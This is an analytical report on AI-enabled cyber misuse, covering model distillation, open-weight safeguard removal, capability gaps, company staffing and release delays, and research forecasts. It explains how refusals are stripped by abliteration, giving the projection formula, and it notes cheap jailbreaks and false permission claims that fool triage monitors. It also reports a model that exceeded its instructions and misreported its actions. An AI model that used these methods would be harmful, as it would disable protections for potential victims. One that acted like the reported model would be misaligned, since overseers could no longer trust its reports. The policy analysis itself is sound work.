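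According to Anthropic, Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, set out to copy hacking skill from American models. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, it turned public lists of vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges and tried to have Fable solve them. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu instead collected answers from another American developer's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Its employees chose these two models because they judged the safeguards weaker. If Anthropic's account is right, strict safeguards also protect a model from being copied, but a rival model with weaker safeguards can supply much the same training material.

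Banning accounts is less effective. After Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes transcripts less useful for training, and it can require proof of identity from suspicious accounts. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't available to the public, although outsiders once gained access to Mythos through a vendor.

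In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) warned that some measures against distillation could divert resources from other important threats. Toner recommended measures that also help against those threats, such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse. This advice seems right, since criminals and rival developers use the same networks of fake accounts.

### Why an open model's safeguards come off

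When a company releases a model's weights, attackers don't have to steal or copy the model. A classifier protects an open-weight model only if the person running it also runs the classifier, which an attacker won't do.

Refusals are part of the model, but they are easy to remove. One method is to retrain it on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. Another, often called abliteration, needs no retraining. The user records the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, on requests it refuses and on requests it answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *r*, that goes with refusing. Scaled to length one, *r* can then be subtracted from any internal state *h*:

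*h′ = h − (h · r) r*

The model then has much less of the signal that leads it to refuse, while most of its other abilities survive.

In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper estimates that retraining costs a few thousand dollars at most. Many attackers don't have to pay that, because other people have already shared models with the refusals removed. Casper says a search of Hugging Face now turns up 15,000 of these models, about twice the roughly 7,000 reported in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025).

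Filtering the training data is more durable because the model never learns the harmful material. Casper found that filtering makes a model about ten times as resistant to tampering, but that current techniques withstand a couple of hundred steps of retraining at best. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful programming assistant, whereas much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

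Testing before release can still stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model that it cannot recall. The developer should remove the model's refusals itself and then measure how well the model hacks, because attackers will use that version. Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test* calls for tests of how well a model resists abliteration (editing its weights to remove refusals), and for legal duties on companies that run open models for customers. Those companies can at least monitor what their customers do.

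A staged release gives a developer time to see how people misuse a model on the developer's own servers before deciding whether to publish the weights. In November Alibaba kept its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed and promised smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Alibaba also strengthened the model's security after worries about open-weight models and hacking. It may have kept the weights for commercial reasons, but the delay still helps defenders.

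### How far behind the open models are

Four sets of tests give a rough picture. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes tests by AISI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Shen (2026) covers the third set in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, in Russian, reports on tests by the company Vals.

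| Open model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's 70 short tasks | About 4 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated networks | About 7 months behind |
| Kimi K3 | Joint British and American test | 32.2 percent; top American models averaged 76.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of cyber ability | 6–7 months behind |
| DeepSeek | Vals' two simulated company networks | 73 percent; OpenAI's best restricted cyber model got 81 |

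The gap seems to have narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured earlier. It looks smallest in the Vals test, but the models there were following multi-step instructions, so the result is weaker evidence that DeepSeek could plan an attack by itself.

Closed models still have a real lead on the hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the hardened network that both Astra models took over. Casper expects an open model to match Sol at hacking by around Christmas, and such a model would presumably fail on that network too. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so a lag of six or seven months would put an open equivalent in March or April 2027.

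Attackers who want a better model before then can look for a closed one with weak safeguards. In July, FAR.AI's tests cheaply broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not those on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhipu's alleged change of target suggests that people who want to misuse models compare the models' safeguards.

### Where the first major attack will come from

Casper and colleagues (2026) expect that the first major terrorist attack enabled by AI will use an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. Their paper, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, imagines that such an attack has happened and works out which decisions led to it. They count an attack as major if it kills or badly injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage.

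Casper argues that developers of closed models already have good tools. They can use automated attacks to find a model's weaknesses, train the model to resist such attacks, monitor whole conversations and restrict suspicious users. A developer that does all of this well is very hard to exploit. Most developers of open models can do little of it, and some developers of closed models don't try. Dangerous abilities also spread sooner or later, so an attacker who can't get past the best safeguards only has to wait for a less protected model to gain the same abilities.

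Some recent hacking fits the prediction. The attack on a European telecommunications company ran on a DeepSeek model, and the Cairn campaign probably did too. But the spies and extortionists in Anthropic's September report used closed Claude models. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, reports that investigators for the US Congress got workable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The article also draws on its own interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, which found that they had used major frontier systems to improve their weapons and tactics.

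These cases show that attackers get a good deal of help from well-known closed products, but they don't refute the prediction. None is known to have reached the prediction's threshold, and Anthropic can report only misuse of its own models. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. That preference could favour an ordinary chatbot over an open model that needs rented hardware.

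The phrase "poorly safeguarded" is the weakest part of the prediction, because after an attack people could apply it to almost any closed model that had failed. Setting a cut-off beforehand would fix this. For example, a model could count as poorly safeguarded if FAR.AI's method finds a universal jailbreak for less than $1,000. The prediction would then be wrong if the attack came through Fable 5 or through weights stolen from a careful developer.

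For large-scale hacking, Casper is probably right. An automated campaign sends requests for days or weeks, so a careful developer has many chances to notice it, whereas a private copy of an open model may run with nobody watching. The argument is weaker for a bomb plot, where a few answers from a chatbot may be enough.

### What defenders get from open models

Defenders also benefit when no developer controls the model they use. Hugging Face could investigate its own break-in only because GLM-5.2 ran on its machines and didn't refuse. A hospital or a bank can use an open model to examine stolen files without sending them to another company, and Rescorla's blog, Educated Guesswork, lists the need to trust the provider as a risk of hosted models. A government order also can't switch off a model that a defender has already downloaded, the way the June order switched off Fable and Mythos.

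In the Vals tests, an attack cost $17 to $46 in tokens with GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek, an open model. At those prices, a firm testing 1,000 of its systems would pay up to $46,000 with GPT-6 Sol and up to $3,000 with DeepSeek. Vals's head, Rayan Krishnan, thinks the difference gives defenders a strong incentive to choose open models.

Open release lowers costs for attackers as much as for defenders. The defensive case for it is strongest for models that add little to what attackers can already download, and weakest for the first open model that can take over a hardened network. Delaying that model's open release by some months would do defenders little harm if they had cheap access to a hosted version that didn't refuse their work, but Hugging Face had no such access in July.

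### What a nine-month lead is worth

If a developer gives defenders a safeguarded model in January and an open model matches it in October, the safeguards have kept the model's abilities from most attackers for nine months. The benefit depends on how many flaws defenders repaired in that time.

Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws that no earlier model could, and maintainers fix 80 a month. By the time the open model arrives nine months later, they have fixed 720. If 60 percent of the affected computers have installed each fix by then, about 43 percent of the original exposure is gone (60 percent of 720 is 432, out of 1,000). The table shows how this result changes with the length of the lead and the speed of repair.

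| Lead | Fixes a month | Flaws fixed | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80 | 240 | 14% |
| 5 months | 80 | 400 | 24% |
| 9 months | 80 | 720 | 43% |
| 5 months | 160 | 800 | 48% |
| 9 months | 160 | 1,000 | 60% |

Nine months is longer than the lags in most of the recent tests, so the five-month row is more realistic. With a five-month lag, doubling the rate of repair reduces exposure slightly more than four extra months of secrecy would. Faster installation also helps. If the rate of repair doubled and 90 percent of computers had the fixes after five months, 72 percent of the exposure would be gone.

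As the three-month row shows, a criminal group that stole the weights at the end of March could start looking for the 760 unrepaired flaws six months before the open model came out.

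## Staff, money and time inside AI companies

How fast a developer can build safeguards and review suspicious accounts depends on its staff, its money and the time it allows before the next model. Anthropic's resources are a good place to start because the company published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public in November.

### What Anthropic can afford

Anthropic can clearly afford to pay a hundred safeguards engineers. It took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $120 million a day, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If each engineer cost $1 million a year, employing a hundred for a year would cost less than one day's revenue. The company also had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus on the thezvi blog, and the share sale raised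 another $81 billion.

Computing power is a bigger expense. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its revenue. If all of that had gone on answering customers, checking every exchange with a classifier that uses a tenth as much computing power as the main model would have added $895 million, more than the company's operating loss of $693 million. The true figure would be lower because some of the money went on training. On the same assumption, if a probe that uses little computing power had passed only 5 percent of the traffic to the classifier, the classifier would have added about $45 million.

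Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the past year, which implies a workforce of more than 5,000. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 86-fold. Revenue therefore doubled about every 3.3 months and headcount about every nine months. Revenue is only a rough guide to workload, but if suspicious sessions grow with use of the models, each employee has far more of them to monitor than two years ago.

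Anthropic makes up some of the difference with its own models, which now help with evaluations and safety audits. In April, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at list price, exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. The list price isn't what that use costs Anthropic, but it gives an idea of how much work the company has handed to its models.

None of these totals shows how many people work on cyber misuse. General safety ratings such as the Future of Life Institute's don't help much either, because the public documents behind them can show that a company has a misuse team but give little evidence of whether the team keeps up with its cases.

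Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse than Fable 5 in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, although Google has far more revenue than Anthropic, so a company's wealth is a poor predictor of its safeguards. OpenAI promised to invest more in safeguards and alignment after its models broke into Hugging Face, but such a promise is hard to check without an amount and a date.

### Moving people in a hurry

In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the staff working on cyber safeguards. Later in the year it moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, most of them from the teams that train its models or run them for customers. According to Mathur, it announced on November 30 that more than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders. If the two groups total about 150 people, they make up at most 3 percent of the workforce. Their work spans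 all four areas, and only some of it concerns misuse.

A company with this many engineers can evidently find more people within weeks, but a team that doubles in a month has to train its new members. If 20 experienced people take on 20 newcomers who work at half speed at first, and training them takes a quarter of the experienced people's time, the team of 40 initially does the work of 25 experienced people. Anthropic also needed another round of transfers within six months of the first, which suggests that the first hadn't provided enough permanent staff for the models that followed.

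Newcomers who have trained large models can probably help to build a classifier or secure a computing cluster, but they may lack the experience to investigate a criminal group or judge whether a user is a real penetration tester. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, is due to resume in January, and the teams that gave up staff may want them back then.

People who understand both AI and hacking seem to be scarce. One sign is that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all relied on the same small firm, Irregular, to test their models' hacking ability. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice it was known for. That helps Anthropic, but specialists who move from one developer to another don't increase the number working in the industry.

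Departures can cancel out hiring. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, covered one in September, but a single resignation is little evidence about turnover. To measure turnover, an outsider would need to know how many people left the safeguards teams in a year, how large the teams were, and how long it took to replace those who left.

### What the companies held back

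By September, Amodei (2026) no longer thought that more staff and money would be enough, and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies also had to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed something this year, though not always because of misuse.

| When | What the company held back | Main reason | What continued |
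|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | Hacking ability | Selected defenders had access from April |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's unauthorised behaviour | Other GPT-6 models |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic: general release of some new frontier models | Weak misuse classifiers | Models already on sale |
| November 2026 to January 2027, or later | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Security of the weights, and alignment | Smaller-scale research |

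News reports have sometimes treated Anthropic's two autumn delays as one. The six-week delay applies to the start of pretraining, long before a model is ready for release, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presents it as a delay to a model's release. The separate hold on releases has no fixed end date. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports it as a pause to let safety measures catch up with development.

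For cyber misuse, the hold on releases is the more important of the two. Amodei writes that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic can therefore notice such a gap and has the authority to delay a product because of it. It also restricted employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. But the classifiers had fallen behind within months of a launch for which the company had doubled its cyber safeguards staff. Anthropic can still have its safeguards ready when it releases a model, but in this case it can do so only by delaying the release.

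OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual conference for developers. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reports that the model had gone beyond its instructions and misreported what it had done. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. So the company's researchers can stop a launch even at a bad time, which is the kind of authority a safety team needs. The decision is weaker evidence about misuse, because the problem was how the model itself behaved, not how well it resisted malicious users.

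The halt applied to one version. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had launched two other GPT-6 models the week before and promised more soon. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. The same article mentions a report that OpenAI had temporarily stopped training some of its most advanced models. On November 30, hours after Amodei announced the training delay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The proposal, described in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), is about future systems and doesn't delay a current one.

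Outsiders must take most of this on trust. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The essay still accepts that Anthropic did move something, because the October prospectus had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. I also think the delay is probably real, but Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to end it.

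### What six weeks buys

Amodei calls the delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model of AI progress that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

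The number is so small because research doesn't stop during the delay. Anthropic's staff can continue with smaller experiments and use what they learn when the large training run begins. Amodei acknowledges that this will make up for only part of the delay.

The delay is worth more than two or three days to the people building safeguards. A hundred people working for six weeks put in 600 person-weeks, or about 12 person-years, before the next model starts training. The forecast covers when dangerous abilities arrive but doesn't measure how well prepared the company is when they do. But the extra preparation protects only Anthropic's models, so it won't stop attackers who use DeepSeek's.

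Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day waiting period, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that continuing this while AI increasingly speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The effect is larger than the training delay's because the wait applies to every new frontier model. Security and safety work is exempt once a model is cleared for internal use, so safeguards staff would get a short head start. The weakness, TechTrenches notes, is that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

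Faster AI development shortens any head start a company has in building safeguards. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, if a safeguard took six months to build last year, the team would now have to build it in three months to keep pace with the models.

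### A queue that doubles every four months

Suppose a developer's detectors flag 500 accounts a day for human review, and an analyst can close 40 cases a day. The developer would need 13 analysts. If the number of cases doubled every four months, it would need 100 analysts after a year.

| Month | Cases a day | Analysts needed | Share that software must close if the team stays at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
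| 0 | 500 | 13 | None |
| 4 | 1,000 | 25 | 48% |
| 8 | 2,000 | 50 | 74% |
| 12 | 4,000 | 100 | 87% |

Without new hires or automation, the company would have a backlog of about 425,000 cases by the end of the year. Hiring 87 more analysts at that point would stop the backlog from growing but not reduce it, because the resulting team of 100 could close only the 4,000 new cases that arrive each day.

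A company that hires steadily will still be short of analysts if its hiring lags behind its caseload. If the caseload doubles every four months, and it takes four months to find and train an analyst, a company that hires for today's caseload will always have half the analysts it needs. Cases also arrive at weekends, so keeping 100 analysts at work every day takes 140 people on five-day weeks, not counting holiday cover.

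At $300,000 each, those 140 people would cost $42 million a year, or about eight hours of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic could afford that, but it could well have trouble finding 127 qualified people in a year.

The growth rate is an assumption, but a plausible one for a company whose revenue has doubled every 3.3 months. Better detectors could slow the growth. A one-off cut of 60 percent, like the drop in interventions that Anthropic expected from Fable 5.1's safeguards, would reduce 4,000 cases to 1,600, which 40 analysts could handle. At the assumed rate, the caseload would return to 4,000 in a little over five months.

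### What automated triage misses

A developer in this position will probably let an AI model close most cases and send the rest to people, which can work well. Suppose one flagged account in 100 belongs to an attacker, so 40 of the 4,000 daily cases are real. The model closes 3,480 cases and passes 520 to the 13 analysts. If it wrongly closes 5 percent of the real cases, the analysts still receive 38 of the 40, and about one in every 14 cases they review is real, instead of one in 100.

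The other two attackers carry on, and over a year at that volume the software would miss about 730. Staff could look for these mistakes by rechecking 100 closed cases a day, which would take two and a half analysts. With two attackers among 3,480 closed cases, they would find one about every 17 days. By then it might be too late to stop the attack, and the analysts would have few examples to learn from.

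Attackers can also try to make their activity look like the cases that software closes. Talos saw false claims of permission work on AI models. Repeated through a long session, such claims might also lead a triage model to classify the activity as an authorised test. Some of Anthropic's monitors made a similar mistake when they missed Mythos 5's break-in.

A company could measure the error rate faster by planting known attacks in the queue. If the triage software closed 50 of 1,000 planted cases, staff would learn within days that it misses about 5 percent of such attacks. However, staff can only plant attacks they have already thought of, and the software might miss new methods much more often. Experienced analysts are best placed to recognise new methods, but the software was meant to save their time.

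### Does competition punish delay?

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. The company was closing a funding round that valued it at over $61 billion, and its rivals were preparing their own releases. Chief executive Dario Amodei postponed the launch for tests, which took nearly a week and showed that the model was less dangerous than feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says Amodei found even this short delay painful because of market pressure.

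Mint reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing. About half falls due by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $2 billion a week. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.3 billion a week, so the company needs to keep growing, and releasing a model late makes that harder. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

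Enforcing the terms of service also costs money, because a company that catches more abusers will lose some paying customers. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms. For the first nine months, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Much of it probably came from other AI developers copying its models rather than from hackers.

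Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the November delay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced it. The rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because a major stock index was adding the company that day and funds that track the index had to buy its shares. Shareholders would also struggle to force a faster schedule, since Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

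Waiting was also easier for Anthropic because it had new products to sell. It released Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the announcement. Holding back Mythos earlier in the year was a greater sacrifice. Amodei has said that the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so. Even so, Anthropic later completed the largest initial share sale on record, which suggests that a leading company can survive a delay of that length.

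A company that is behind its rivals is less able to wait. Amodei argues that responsible companies can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy their practices to attract staff and customers, but concedes that this works better when the responsible company leads. OpenAI provided some evidence for such a race when it followed Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company, although Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither has given them the full access of an employee.

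In October, Mowshowitz interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The November measures went somewhat further, but they are still small compared with what Amodei wants the whole industry to do. Employees of several leading developers have signed an open letter asking for the ability to slow AI development when necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that this requires cooperation between companies, and eventually governments, and that they must prepare for it before they need it. Without that cooperation, each company has to weigh the safety it gains from waiting against the customers it may lose to a rival that doesn't wait. Some of those customers will be attackers looking for weaker safeguards.

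## How existential-risk research centres have responded

Research centres that study threats to human survival do not sell AI models, so they do not face the same commercial pressure as AI companies, which may lose customers to a rival if they delay a model. The centres were writing about cyber misuse years before AI agents were commercially available. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) works on dangers that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, according to *Our Research*, published by its parent body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did similar work until the university closed it in 2024. GovAI, a nonprofit that began inside the Oxford institute, studies how companies and governments should manage advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, does research and publishes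 a newsletter on AI risk.

The centres' first broad study of misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), came out in February 2018. It covered how people might use AI to harm others through computers, physical attacks and politics. It left out accidents and considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. Seven of the 26 authors came from the Future of Humanity Institute, four from CSER and three from OpenAI, one of whom, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic.

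### From a break-in to a catastrophe

One reason for these centres to study cyberattacks, even though a very damaging one would leave nearly everyone alive, is that computers control power, water and hospitals. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* argues that such attacks have been limited because the states capable of them have shown restraint. That restraint would no longer protect anyone if AI gave the same ability to small groups that answer to nobody.

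In a July 2026 report summarised in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, Matthew van der Merwe sets the threshold for a catastrophic cyberattack on the American power grid at a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about 700 million person-days without power, some 10,000 times the disruption from the largest recorded cyberattack on a grid, which caused about 70,000 person-days, equivalent to 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

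Brundage and colleagues also worried about attacks on AI systems themselves. They thought very capable systems might one day have a "just add your own goals" property, so that anyone who hacked or copied one could turn it to a new purpose. This argument is hard to test because the amount of harm would depend on systems that don't exist yet.

Brundage and colleagues expected that if victims can rarely trace or punish attackers, a constant stream of small and medium-sized attacks would gradually erode trust between citizens and governments, and between governments. That could make a war or a pandemic harder to handle. They thought the most destructive attacks, such as one on a weapons facility, were the least likely, because the organisations with most to lose can afford the best defences.

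Nobody has shown that any of these chains of events ends in extinction. The case for studying cyber misuse is much stronger if the concern is a disaster with millions of victims. There is also a practical reason to study it. Criminals try to get past safeguards against hacking every day, so researchers can see whether those safeguards work. They have far fewer chances to see safeguards against biological weapons tested.

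### The forecasts of 2018

When Brundage and colleagues wrote their report, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. Their central forecast concerned a criminal's trade-off between sending the same crude email to a million people and spending an hour researching one person and writing a message that person will believe.

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken the trade-off between the scale of an attack and its success rate across most kinds of hacking, which would bring in more attackers and make smaller targets worth attacking. For example, if a crude phishing email fools one reader in 10,000, a million of them produce 100 victims. If a careful email fools one reader in 20 but takes an hour to write, a 40-hour week produces two victims. Software that could write a million careful emails would produce 50,000.

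| Forecast | Evidence by late 2026 | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| More people can attack, and more often | One hacker's agents tried 1,200 websites in about three weeks | Right about scale, less certain about who gains |
| Attacks combine large scale with careful work | The same agents spent hours on a subtle weakness at one large company | Right |
| AI speeds up finding flaws and writing exploits | AI helped researchers turn the PHP flaws into a working attack | Right |
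| Attackers copy a hosted model by questioning it | Anthropic alleges 151 million exchanges by operators linked to Alibaba | Partly right: this copies abilities, not the weights themselves |
| Attacks become harder to trace | Microsoft linked ARTEX attacks to named groups | Unclear, because the best-hidden attackers don't appear in the evidence |

The forecast about imitating voices also came true. ASIS International, a body for security professionals, describes fraudsters who clone the voices of executives and relatives to trick people into sending money. The Frontier Model Forum cites malware, first seen in autumn 2025, that uses a general-purpose AI model to write its harmful functions as needed.

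Evidence is weaker on how much AI helps beginners. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) undertook their RAND study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, because a significant gap remained in knowledge about how the risk is spread across attackers, especially those below expert level. An unskilled hacker breached 14 companies with Claude and Codex this year, but one case doesn't show what most beginners could do.

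The report's forecast was too early. Its five-year period ended in early 2023, but the agent-driven break-ins began in late 2025. At the time, 62 percent of people surveyed at Black Hat, a security conference, expected attackers to use AI within twelve months. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, gave a range of five to ten years in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, which has fitted events better. The error did little harm, since anyone who acted on the warning would have had more time to prepare.

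The paper's scenarios also relied on more specialised software. In one, criminals combine neural networks with fuzzing, a method of feeding a program many odd inputs until it fails. They use the results to build WannaLaugh, a worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine) that infects hundreds of millions of devices. Tens of millions of people pay €300 each to get their data back. Hackers in 2026 have mostly used general-purpose models that anyone can rent or download. The developer of a hosted model therefore has a chance to notice an attack being prepared, which the maker of a fuzzing tool would not have.

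Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts. A plausible scenario with no date or probability is hard to prove wrong, because a matching event could always happen later. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* improves on this by making nine falsifiable predictions.

### What became of the four recommendations

Brundage and colleagues first asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers and to avoid measures that held back research without a matching benefit. Britain has since set up AISI, and the United States CAISI, to test models alongside AI companies. But in June the American government still had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak, and its order against Fable 5 cut off everyone, including defenders.

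Existential-risk research centres have asked AI researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and to let the risk of misuse influence what they work on. Developers have responded unevenly. Anthropic and OpenAI now test for hacking ability and hold models back, but FAR.AI could break the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 for about $58.

The paper's third recommendation was to borrow methods from fields such as computer security. Developers have adopted red-teaming, which the paper singled out as valuable. They were much slower to adopt another suggestion, a confidential way to report flaws in AI systems. Anthropic announced its public programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 more than eight years after the paper appeared.

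Finally, Brundage and colleagues wanted more kinds of people in the discussion, including civil society, businesses and the public. It is hard to say how far this has happened, but the reason for it has become clearer. They pointed out that small firms, poorer countries and individuals would need defences that were cheap or built into the products they used. During the PHP emergency, OVHcloud's customers had such protection, but organisations running old versions on their own servers did not.

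Two of the report's other ideas closely resemble current practice. The report asked whether a provider could sell the use of a model without giving customers the model itself, and how long that would remain effective as computing power spread. It also suggested sharing offensive tools only among trusted organisations that would use them to find flaws, which is roughly how Project Glasswing works. The resemblance doesn't prove that the report caused either development, but Amodei and Jack Clark, who both co-wrote it, went on to co-found Anthropic and may have brought the ideas with them.

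### CSER's reported warning in 2026

On June 26, 2026, the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that CSER had published a new warning about AI and crime. According to the article, the researchers consider cybercrime perhaps the most immediate risk from advanced AI. They accept that developers have safeguards against many kinds of misuse, but warn that more capable systems could still greatly reduce the skill a sophisticated attack requires. They recommend more rigorous testing before release, more openness from developers and closer cooperation between governments, but do not want AI development halted.

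The article is a weak basis for saying what CSER found, because it gives no title or author for CSER's work. Its specific evidence comes from other organisations. It takes the claim that some hacking abilities double every eight months from AISI, which had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February. Its urgency comes largely from the Five Eyes warning of June 22, in which the agencies wrote that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). The article includes no test of a particular company's safeguards, so it adds little to the evidence on whether developers keep pace.

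### What a computer worm might cost

Companies test whether a model can write exploits, but a test score doesn't show how much damage would follow. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, John Halstead and Luca Righetti try to connect test scores to damage for worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. Both spread in 2017 with the help of an exploit leaked from the NSA.

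Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle for most attackers is getting what they call an elite exploit. It has to spread without anybody clicking on anything, let the attacker run code on a distant machine with high privileges, and work against widely used software. If AI removes that obstacle, the damage depends on how many groups gain the ability, how many of those are willing to release a worm, and how much each worm destroys. In simplified form:

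*yearly damage = groups × share able × chance that an able group releases a worm × damage per worm*

Suppose there are 200 moderately skilled groups, AI enables a quarter of them to release a worm, each of those has a 2 percent chance per year of doing so, and a worm does $5 billion of damage. The expected result is one worm and $5 billion of damage a year. A safeguard that limited this ability to 5 percent of the groups would cut the expected damage to $1 billion. But if each able group's yearly chance of releasing a worm were 0.2 percent, the expected damage would be $500 million even without the safeguard. Willingness therefore matters as much as ability, and it is much harder to measure. Criminals who want money have little reason to destroy data they could hold to ransom.

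GovAI estimated such numbers using past cases and a pilot survey of security experts and successful forecasters. It found that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build elite exploits, the extra damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. GovAI also asked respondents to suppose that this ability were widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the yearly damage they expected rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

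GovAI stresses that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary, so the dollar figures are best read as orders of magnitude. The definition of an elite exploit is probably more useful to developers, because it gives them something specific to test for. October's PHP flaws came fairly close to meeting it, but the attack was unreliable and web servers usually run PHP code with limited privileges, which would have made it hard for a worm to spread.

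The Frontier Model Forum considers expected harm the best basis for a capability threshold but very hard to estimate. The worm model is a first attempt at such an estimate for one kind of attack. It offers less guidance on how to reduce the risk, since the experts GovAI consulted disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would work best. A developer whose model can write elite exploits would still have to decide this for itself.

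### GovAI's review of safeguards

On August 28, Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and others published GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*. It covers misuse by non-state groups for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each of five safeguards, the paper describes what developers do, how widely they do it, the evidence that it works, its limits and what researchers should study next.

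| Level | Safeguard | Does it still help once anyone can download the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Filtering the training data | Yes, though it suits hacking poorly |
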